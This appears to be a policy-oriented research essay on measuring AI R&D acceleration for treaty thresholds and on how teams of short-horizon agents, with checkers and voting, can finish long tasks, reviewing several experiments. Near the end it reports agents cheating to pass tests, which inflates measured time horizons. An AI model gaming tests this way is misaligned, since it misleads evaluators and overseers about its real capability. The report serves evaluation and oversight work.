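Evaluators can detect a change in the rate of progress only after several models have departed from the old trend, and outsiders detect it even later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could attribute the rise to a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that this explanation no longer fits when unreleased models are included.

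Anthropic's safety policy shows how slowly such a threshold can work. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document put the figure just below 2 and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which is about how long horizons take to double at the November growth rate.

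The parties could respond by lowering the threshold, to 1.5 for example. But with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2, they would have to expect false alarms. They could also use tests of research ability for earlier warning, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but they would then have to choose again between testing models, agents and teams.

### Dangers outside AI research

A model might be able to run a month-long cyberattack without speeding up its developer's research at all, perhaps because the developer had forbidden using it for research. Amodei's waiting period would create this situation for 60 to 90 days after each major advance. The restriction would not bind thieves who copied the model during that time. A horizon test is better in this respect because it measures what an AI can do, whether or not anyone is using it that way.

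Amodei would address other dangers with other rules. His principles include risk assessments and mandatory outside testing, and he would let the government block a release or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. That is reasonable for a law with many parts, but a treaty whose only trigger was research speed would lack these safeguards.

### Comparing rival states

The ratio compares a company's rate of progress with its own past rate, which makes it a poor way to compare competitors. If one developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20, its rate has doubled. A developer that went from 20 points a year to 30 is still moving faster, but its rate has risen by only half. A new laboratory has no earlier rate to use. A government expecting a treaty might even exaggerate its past progress so that later acceleration looked smaller.

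A rival's inspectors would also have to see the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies' secrets, but they could hide one developer pulling far ahead, and a foreign government would still have to trust whoever added them up.

The AI Futures Project argues that rules confined to one country are not enough. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. In his group's model, if every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive a median of about two months later, with high uncertainty. Automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about three and a half to five months later. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress,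 and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, though he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei believes America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. If Lifland is right about the years required, a measure of research speed would have to work between rival governments, where it is least reliable.

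Measuring AI's effect on AI research is therefore better as a backup to a horizon cutoff than as a replacement. The parties could agree that if evaluators inside a company find an acceleration above 1.5, this would start an urgent review instead of an automatic halt. This would cover a laboratory with ten thousand short-horizon agents, a case that even a team test might miss.

The measure could also show that a horizon cutoff is in the wrong place. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, and in November it estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but unless they were several times longer, a cutoff of 167 hours would come too late to prevent such a doubling.

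## Whether short-horizon agents can be combined to finish long tasks

A team of agents can finish longer tasks than a single agent by checking each piece of work and redoing the bad ones. How much this helps depends heavily on the kind of work. Dividing the task among agents is not enough by itself, and in the simplest model of how agents fail, it does not change the chance of success.

### Splitting without checking

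Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes in the time a skilled person would take. If H is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length L is

P(L) = 2^(−L/H)

H works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a 162-hour task, six times its horizon, is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

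Ord fitted this curve to METR's early results and found that it matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He thought this was probably because long tasks consist of many steps, failing any one step can ruin the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and did not run a formal statistical comparison.

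Suppose a planner cuts the 162-hour job into n equal pieces and gives each to a fresh agent. The job succeeds only if every piece is right, so the chance is

(2^(−L/(nH)))^n = 2^(−L/H)

The number of pieces, n, cancels out, so splitting the task doesn't change the chance of completing it. With twelve pieces of 13.5 hours each, each agent succeeds about 71% of the time, but all twelve succeed together only 1.6% of the time, the same as one agent doing the whole task alone. The team may finish sooner, but its time horizon is the same as a single agent's.

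### Checking each piece

Now add a checker that accepts every correct piece and wrongly passes a bad one with probability f. Whenever it rejects a piece, a new agent tries again from scratch. For a piece of length s, the chance that one attempt is correct is q = 2^(−s/H). An attempt is correct and accepted with probability q, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − q)f. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the team tries again. The chance that the piece it finally accepts is correct is therefore

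q / (q + (1 − q)f)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version of this result, which also covers checkers that reject good work. A job of length L has L/s pieces, and the team's 50% horizon is the length at which they all come out right half the time:

T = s · ln 2 / ln(1 + (1 − q)f/q)

In the 162-hour example, q is 0.707. If the checker passes one in ten bad pieces, each accepted piece is correct 96% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 61% of the time. The team's horizon is then about 230 hours, more than eight times each member's.

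Each piece takes 1.36 attempts on average, so the agents do only about 220 hours' worth of work to finish a 162-hour job, not counting the checks. If each piece is limited to five attempts, the chance of success is still about 60%, but it falls to 49% with a limit of three.

Dividing the work into smaller pieces raises T, but only towards a limit of H/f, which is 270 hours here. With pieces of 54 hours, twice the agent's horizon, T is about 143 hours. Because of this limit, the forty-agent team in the earlier example could reach 400 hours with 27-hour agents only if its checker passed at most 6.75% of bad pieces, however finely the planner divided the work.

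### How much bad work real checkers pass

The usual checker in programming is a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Iyengar measured how often such tests pass wrong programs, using a larger set of tests to identify the wrong ones. On short exercises, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. He also tested language models as judges of answers to competition mathematics problems, and they accepted 51% of the wrong answers.

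| Share of wrong pieces that pass | Chance of finishing the 162-hour job | Team horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 1.6% | 27 hours |
| 51% (model judges, mathematics) | 10% | 49 hours |
| 31% (unit tests, GPT-4o's programs) | 23% | 77 hours |
| 10% (the example above) | 61% | 230 hours |
| 1.5% (unit tests, Vicuna-7B's programs) | 93% | about 1,500 hours |

The table applies each error rate to the same 27-hour agents and 13.5-hour pieces. The real rates come from exercises that take minutes, so they show how much checkers vary but not how well a particular checker would do on two days of work.

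A checker does less harm by rejecting correct work than by accepting wrong work, because the team can retry a rejected piece, while a wrong piece that passes stays in the job. If the checker rejects a fifth of correct pieces and passes a tenth of wrong ones, the chance of finishing the job falls only from 61% to 55%.

The highest rate for unit tests comes from a much stronger model than the lowest, and Iyengar found the same pattern across 17 models. A weak model's faulty program often fails the first test, whereas a strong model's errors tend to be subtle enough that the tests miss them. A developer that improves its agents without improving its tests would therefore gain less than the agents' longer horizon suggests.

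Weak models still do worse overall because they produce many more wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more of the weak models' accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of a strong model's first attempt. The researchers point out that proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, are an exception. A wrong proof cannot pass, however many times the model retries.

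Using several judges reduces f only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same method cut that share by a quarter. A developer would have to test its checkers on the work in question to know whether adding more was worth the expense.

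### The million-step experiment

When a piece has one short correct answer, a team can vote on it without a separate checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, have agents answer the same small question independently until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

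1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting every step of an N-step task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power N. Suppose agents err once in a thousand steps. Without voting, they would have an even chance of completing about 690 steps. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and they would have an even chance of completing about 690 million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks.

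Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and made separate agent calls for each move. Each call included the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and the agent had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion, and accepted an answer only when it led every other by three votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

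The same kind of model working alone on such a puzzle goes wrong within a few hundred moves, so the experiment is strong evidence that error correction can work at very large scale. It is weaker evidence that agents can combine to do long projects, because this puzzle is unusually easy to split. The rules fix where each step begins and ends, a short description of the position contains everything the next agent needs, and nobody has to fit the finished moves together. The researchers also supplied the strategy, to separate the ability to follow a plan from the ability to devise one.

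The puzzle would not be a long task by METR's standard either. A person making a move every two seconds would need about 580 hours, but METR's testers have programming tools and could take minutes to write a short program that lists all the moves. Meyerson and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning.

Voting would also be harder to use on ordinary work. Two good agents will nearly always give the same next move in the puzzle, but they could write different programs that both work. Meyerson and colleagues' software counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly. They suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this would bring back the problem of unreliable judges. A preliminary version of their system also split tasks by itself, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

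### Pieces that no retry will fix

The calculations above treat repeated attempts at the same piece of a task as independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* how much depends on this assumption. On the Towers of Hanoi, the models they tested had a low error rate at every step. On Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, most steps were nearly error-free, but a few went wrong more than half the time. At those steps, the agents tended to choose the same wrong move, so adding votes did not help.

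When each step was a separate call, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on Checkers Jumping with more than 11 pieces a side, even with voting. The 11-piece version takes only 143 moves. Splitting the task into such small steps had hidden information that the agents needed to notice their errors. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having agents predict eight moves ahead whenever they disagreed, which exposed some mistakes before the team committed to a move. o4-mini could then solve the 13-piece version, which takes 195 moves.

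Ordinary work has such obstacles too. The GPT-5 agent that METR tested failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. It failed about half of all attempts there, so roughly two-thirds of its failures came from tasks that retrying would not solve.

The agent fails a 13.5-hour piece of the 162-hour job 29% of the time on the first attempt. If two-thirds of those failures were permanent, about one piece in five would be impossible for the agent. A job of twelve pieces would then have only a 7% chance of containing no impossible piece, so the team's success rate could not exceed 7% even with a perfect checker. The team's horizon would be about 43 hours instead of 230. For a team with a perfect checker to finish half of such jobs, at most about one piece in 18 could be impossible.

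This estimate is rough because METR's finding concerns one agent, and the share of permanent failures may be smaller in tasks well below the horizon. It also assumes that the pieces of a job fail independently. If the impossible pieces cluster in a few jobs, the team will fail those jobs but can finish many of the rest. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out how value-added tax applies to a sale, makes the same point about errors in general. Success can be higher than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests if errors fall on the same hard cases, or lower if handoffs between agents create new errors. An early mistake can also cause later ones. For example, an agent that misclassifies a product may lead later agents to choose the wrong tax rate and exemption.

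When a model can't do one piece of a task, a team can try dividing that piece differently or giving it to another model. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps of their puzzle, which suggests that mixed teams could do better. In Iyengar's data, however, two models mostly failed the same mathematics problems, and mixing them raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent. In a public test of 500 software repairs, none of the 175 agent systems could do 26 of the repairs, and fewer than 5% of the systems could do 67. A mixed team is worth trying, but a developer can't assume that a second model will be able to do what the first can't.

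### Agents that become more reliable as they go

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which agents fail most often at the beginning of a task. One way to write the new curve is

P(L) = 2^(−(L/H)^k)

where k is about 0.6 for most agents. The old model is the case k = 1. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes the 162-hour job about 13% of the time, instead of 1.6%. METR's logistic curve, with its early slope, gives 18%.

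Splitting the task can now do harm. If each fresh agent goes through the risky opening again, twelve agents without a checker finish the job only 0.4% of the time. With a checker that passes a tenth of bad pieces, they finish 51% of the time and the team's horizon is about 166 hours, well short of 230. Very small pieces are worse still, and with one-hour pieces the team's horizon would be about 69 hours, compared with 267 under the constant-rate model.

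In this version, a single agent attempts the whole job, with the same checker at the end and as many retries as necessary. It succeeds about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the twelve-piece team. But it needs an average of 4.6 full attempts, or about 740 hours' worth of work, compared with about 240 for the team. Nearly all the gain in reliability comes from checking and retrying, and splitting the job mainly reduces the work each retry takes. Splitting may also improve the checks, since a fault is usually easier to find in a small piece than in a finished project.

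The failure rate might also appear to decline because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord noted in his first paper that combining results from such tasks would make agents seem to improve during a task even if none of them did. Fresh agents would then face no special risk at the start, so splitting a task among them would do no harm, but every piece of a hard task would still be hard. METR's data can't establish which explanation is right. They also don't show which curve best fits tasks many times longer than an agent's horizon, and a team's advantage over a single agent depends on that curve.

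### Finding the pieces and joining them

The example so far assumes that the job is already divided into twelve pieces. Someone has to divide it, and a bad division may not show until the pieces fail to fit together. Suppose this planning would take a person another 16 hours and the checker can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Under the constant-rate model, a 27-hour agent gets the plan right 66% of the time, which lowers the team's chance of finishing the job from 61% to 41%. For jobs that nobody has done before, planning may be most of the difficulty.

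The planner must also explain each piece to the agent that will do it. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, analysed 1,012 records of agent teams and estimated that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses the point. At that rate, all twelve briefs would succeed only 47% of the time. If the checker never noticed the misunderstandings, the chance of finishing the job would fall from 61% to 29%. A checker could catch some misunderstandings by testing each piece against the original requirements, but probably not by relying on the same faulty brief. He considers the estimate pessimistic, partly because teams already in trouble exchange more messages and because he counts a misunderstood assignment as a total loss.

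Information also disappears when one agent summarises its findings for another. In He's data from research agents, when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next step 57% of the time. He treats the rest as lost and concludes that each extra layer of agents cuts the number of findings that reach the top by nearly half. That probably overstates the problem, since an agent can have good reason to ignore a search result. He also argues that layers help because the agent at the top reads much less, so fewer errors enter the one record that lasts for the whole job. With one intermediate layer, it might read 20 summaries instead of 400 findings.

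Joining the pieces can itself be a long task. The 400-hour program described earlier needed 40 hours of design, seven parts of 40 hours each, and 80 hours of joining and repair. If agents with a 27-hour horizon can't divide those stages any further, and the checker passes a tenth of bad work, the joining stage succeeds only 60% of the time, even with retries. The team finishes the whole program about 16% of the time, which is well below half, though a lone agent's chance under the constant-rate model is about 1 in 29,000.

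METR's standard example of a long task, debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, is hard to divide in advance. Agents could take turns, each fixing one fault and leaving notes for the next. This would work if tests showed whether each repair was sound and the notes recorded which approaches had already failed. But if the work depends on a growing sense of how the whole system behaves, much of that understanding may be lost at each change of agent.

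### Which work suits a team

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting the conditions. A long proof can consist of smaller results, and a proof checker verifies each one and confirms that they fit together. The hard part is deciding which smaller results to prove, and a team can still get stuck on one that no agent can prove.

Translating an existing program into another programming language also suits teams of short-horizon agents. The old program shows how to divide the work, and agents can compare the new version's outputs with the old one's. Agents reproducing a published experiment can similarly compare their result with the expected one. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day reproduction project that agents completed in hundreds of short sessions. Success criteria were set before each experiment, and 25 questions were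 referred to a person.

Building new software is moderately suited to being split among short-horizon agents. They can build and test many parts separately, but someone must first decide what the software should do, and agents that misunderstand this may write tests that repeat their mistakes. Choosing a research direction is much less suitable, because doing the research may be the only way to check the choice. Tests can confirm that agents carried out an idea correctly even when the idea is weak.

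A treaty body could therefore get very different team horizons from the same agents by changing the mix of tasks. The team's horizon might be several times that of its best member if the tasks are translations with thorough tests, but barely longer if they are open-ended research.

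## What agent teams have done in tests and in practice

Experiments broadly agree with the calculations. Teams do well when the work splits into independent parts and there is a reliable way to check each one, and often do badly otherwise. Most experiments use tasks that would take a person minutes or hours, so they are weaker evidence about month-long tasks. Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for a team.

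### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. Every setup had the same tools, prompts and total number of steps, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates.

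| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing programs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

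In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third studied operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. By contrast, crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three moves that each depend on the one before. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up steps that a single agent would have spent on the task.

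Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A treaty is concerned with tasks beyond a single agent's horizon, which by definition the agent completes less than half the time, so teams might still help with them. But single agents were also below 45% on the website and command-line tests, where even the best teams gained little. The statistical model behind the estimate explained only about 37% of the variation in held-out results.

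A test of robot control shows more clearly what teams gain on long jobs. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents control 4 to 16 simulated robot arms, which had to pass timbers to each other in mid-air or build a picture from hundreds of cubes. The simulation kept running while the agents computed their next moves, and each run could last up to 24 hours. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 of the 36 tasks. The counts come from one attempt per task, and repeating some of the runs changed the count by one or two, so the four results are effectively equal.

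The teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent on the median task that both completed. With the largest number of arms, the single agent needed a median of 22 hours, while a team with a controller and one worker for each arm needed 5.5 hours. That team used 1.9 times as many tokens as a team that created helpers only when it could divide the work, and the single agent used fewer than either team. If Fan and colleagues had stopped every run after six hours, they would have counted 14 completed tasks for the single agent and 22 or 23 for the teams, so the teams would have looked more capable instead of just faster.

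The main obstacle was working out positions from camera images, and extra agents did not remove it. A single agent that received the true positions completed all 36 tasks.

Results on planning electricity supply are similar. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared single agents and teams, both using GPT-6.1 Sol, on eight power systems. The plans chosen by single agents and teams cost the same for five systems, and the teams' plans cost slightly more for the other three.

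### Giving one agent the same budget

Researchers often compare a team's answer with a single answer from one model. This can make gains from extra computing look like gains from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of teams, mostly on exam-style questions. The team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the team's advantage disappeared when one model could also answer several times and combine the results.

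In results from Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, one model answered correctly 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A vote among the same five agents' first answers, without any debate, reached 74.7% and used less computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens, testing three families of models on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams.

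One reason to expect this on exam questions is that agents with the same question and no tools can't give each other evidence about the answer that the question lacks, so discussion is only one way of using more computing. But an agent on a long practical task learns new things by running code, and it can tell other agents which experiments failed so that they don't repeat them.

The best evidence on such tasks comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They tested agents on 12 tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, exploiting a browser flaw and translating a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could run a program that scored its attempts. Most experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with downloadable weights. Each team had ten agents that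 posted notes on a shared forum, with no manager or assigned roles.

On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten agents working separately. Both sides had ten agents for the same time and kept only their best result, which makes this a strong test. The difference was largest on the mathematical proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 on average and the best of ten teams of ten scored about 55. More separate attempts could not make up for the lack of shared progress, at least up to 100 agents.

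A single agent might have caught up if it had worked for 120 hours instead of 12. Wang and colleagues tested longer sessions on only one task, a machine-learning problem. Doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes for six hours each cost the same as one agent for 12, and raised the average by 5.4 points. The comparison is fair, but a test of two agents on one task can't show how forty agents would do on a month-long project.

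Larger teams did not always do better. Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four it scored lower than a team of 64. The best of ten separate teams of ten also outscored the team of 100 on each task, by 8% to 30%. The researchers ran very few teams of these sizes, so the exact point at which scores begin to fall is uncertain. On web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work.

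Adding a manager also lowered scores on the three tasks where Wang and colleagues reported the comparison. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. In Kim and colleagues' financial tests, teams with a coordinator did best, probably because the research divided into separate subjects and the agents needed each other's findings less.

Teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, teams of the small Qwen model beat five separate agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. The comparison favours Qwen somewhat, because Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by computer time and GPT-5.6 Sol by what OpenAI charges for tokens. In the robot tests, a large token budget did not make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed one task using 25 billion tokens, while GPT-6.1 Sol completed 28 tasks using 27 billion.

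### Splitting only when necessary

In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing team designs and one of their own against three single-agent scaffolds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent solved 57% of 89 command-line tasks and 65% of 51 difficult software repairs. Only two of the nine existing designs beat it on the command-line tasks, and none did on the repairs, where the best of them solved 43%.

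Their own design, GAD, starts with one agent, which can split off part of the job when its work so far gives it a reason to. Each part has written acceptance conditions, and a separate model call with a fresh context checks the finished work against them. GAD solved 72% of the command-line tasks and 67% of the repairs.

Shen and colleagues then disabled splitting and requests for help but left the checks in place. The design still solved 60 command-line tasks, against 64 for the full version and 51 for the best single agent. About nine of the full version's 13 extra successes therefore didn't depend on agents working together. This fits the earlier calculation, in which checking and retrying produced most of a team's gain in reliability. Splitting mattered more on the repairs, where disabling it reduced the number solved from 34 to 27, although the best single agent solved 33.

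The experiment had no overall token limit. On tasks that both solved, GAD used about as many tokens as a single agent, but that comparison leaves out the tasks only GAD solved, which may have required many more.

### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Large projects come closer to the task lengths in a treaty, but they are demonstrations without a control group. Staff at Anthropic ran the three best-known examples, and successes are more likely to become public than failures.

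Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from February 2026 in which sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three families of processor.

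The agents mostly divided the work themselves, without a manager. Each chose a problem and claimed it by writing a small file, so the others would choose something else. Established compiler tests checked the results. Carlini put most of his effort into these tests and the agents' working environment, and added new tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes.

This worked while hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons. But compiling the kernel was effectively one task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini divided the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the randomly chosen files, so different agents could look for different bugs. A person therefore worked out how to split the hardest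 part of the project, and his method required a finished compiler for the same language. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) also qualifies the claim that the agents worked without human help.

The compiler was good but limited. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, called it "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. By the end, new features and repairs often broke parts that had worked. Carlini tried hard to overcome several of the limits but didn't fully succeed.

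Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra writes that projects like this compiler would take a person many weeks or months. Even six full-time weeks, or 240 hours, would be 20 times the horizon. Some of that gap may come from the task rather than the team, because METR's tasks are less precisely specified than a compiler with thousands of ready-made tests. Cotra thought agents might already have horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software jobs, but one of her examples was this compiler, so her estimate already includes whatever the team contributed.

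Carlini does not report a run in which one agent had the same budget. Sixteen agents working continuously for two weeks would average about 2.7 hours per session, and each session began with no memory of the last. The project is good evidence that a series of short sessions can sustain a connected job for weeks when the code, tests and notes record its progress. It is still unknown whether sixteen agents working at once could build something that one agent, restarted as often, could not.

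### Translating Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents took 11 days to convert its 535,496 lines of code, which *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) estimates would have taken a small team of engineers a full year.

Most of the work was easy to divide, because agents could translate the old program's 1,448 files separately. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files. At full scale, he ran four groups of 16 agents. After one agent wrote a piece, two others looked for faults in it. They saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The Rust compiler and Bun's own test suite, which has a million individual checks, also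 tested the code. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output and changed the agents' instructions when he found problems.

No horizon for the pre-release model appears to be public. In the same month, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If Sumner's "small team" means four people, the job is about 8,000 hours of work, or 500 times that limit, but that is only about five and a half hours per file if divided evenly. Much of the job therefore consisted of pieces that a single agent could probably have managed.

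Joining them was harder. Agents added nearly 800,000 lines on the first day, but the first complete draft did not work at all, and they spent much of the remaining time removing compiler errors and getting the tests to pass. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the new version.

### Searching DNA with 950 agents

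The third project used far more agents on a job that needed much less coordination. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a very large DNA database. The search lasted 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours if all of them worked throughout.

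A large sequence database is easy to divide among agents, because they can examine different sequences without waiting for each other. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent made the key observation when it noticed the repeated DNA without using a program designed to find it. No automatic test could establish whether the discovery mattered, and scientists still did not know what the enzyme system does.

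The amount of human guidance behind the CRISPR-like discovery is disputed. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably directed the search more than Anthropic suggested. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but he did not allege deliberate copying.

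There is no published figure for how long the search would take a person, and the model doesn't appear to have a public time horizon. METR's rule for long tasks would exclude such a search anyway. The discovery is evidence that many agents can look in more places than a few can, but it has little bearing on whether they can complete a longer connected job.

### How teams fail

Agents in a team often lack information that a single agent would have. Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge individual steps in 45 command-line tasks. Six existing team designs went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried. In some designs, a newly assigned agent's first two steps failed more than twice as often as its later ones, because it started without enough background. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agents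 that received them.

A single agent's memory fills with material it no longer needs. Early in a run, the agent needed about a third of its earlier steps for its current work, but by the end it needed only 14%, so the useful material became harder to find. Giving each agent in a team a separate memory removes this clutter, but the agents then have to pass on everything that matters to one another.

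Agents also damage each other's work. Two minutes into the full translation of Bun, one agent ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and a later command discarded changes. Sumner banned the commands. Fan and colleagues prevented similar conflicts in the robot tests by letting only one agent control an arm at a time.

Errors can spread as agents build on each other's results. Kim and colleagues calculated an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for teams whose coordinator reviewed the work. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent, not how often the teams failed. The teams' failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

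Copying spreads good work as well as bad. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on its progress, but it can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. Ten separate teams avoid this because a mistaken idea in one doesn't reach the others.

Copying also weakens the checking formula's assumptions that attempts fail independently and that the checker passes a fixed share of bad work. If agents copied a fault that the checker missed, that share would rise during a project. In the earlier example of 27-hour agents, if the share rose from 10% to 51%, the team's horizon would fall from 230 hours to 49. Retrying would also help less, because the new attempt might contain the same fault.

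Agents also sometimes cheat to pass a test, and an evaluator who misses this will overstate their horizon. The effect can be large even for a single agent. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A treaty with a 167-hour cutoff would permit training under the first rule and halt it under the second. For teams, inspectors would need to examine both the final product and how each part of the work passed its checks.

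### Speed, volume and length

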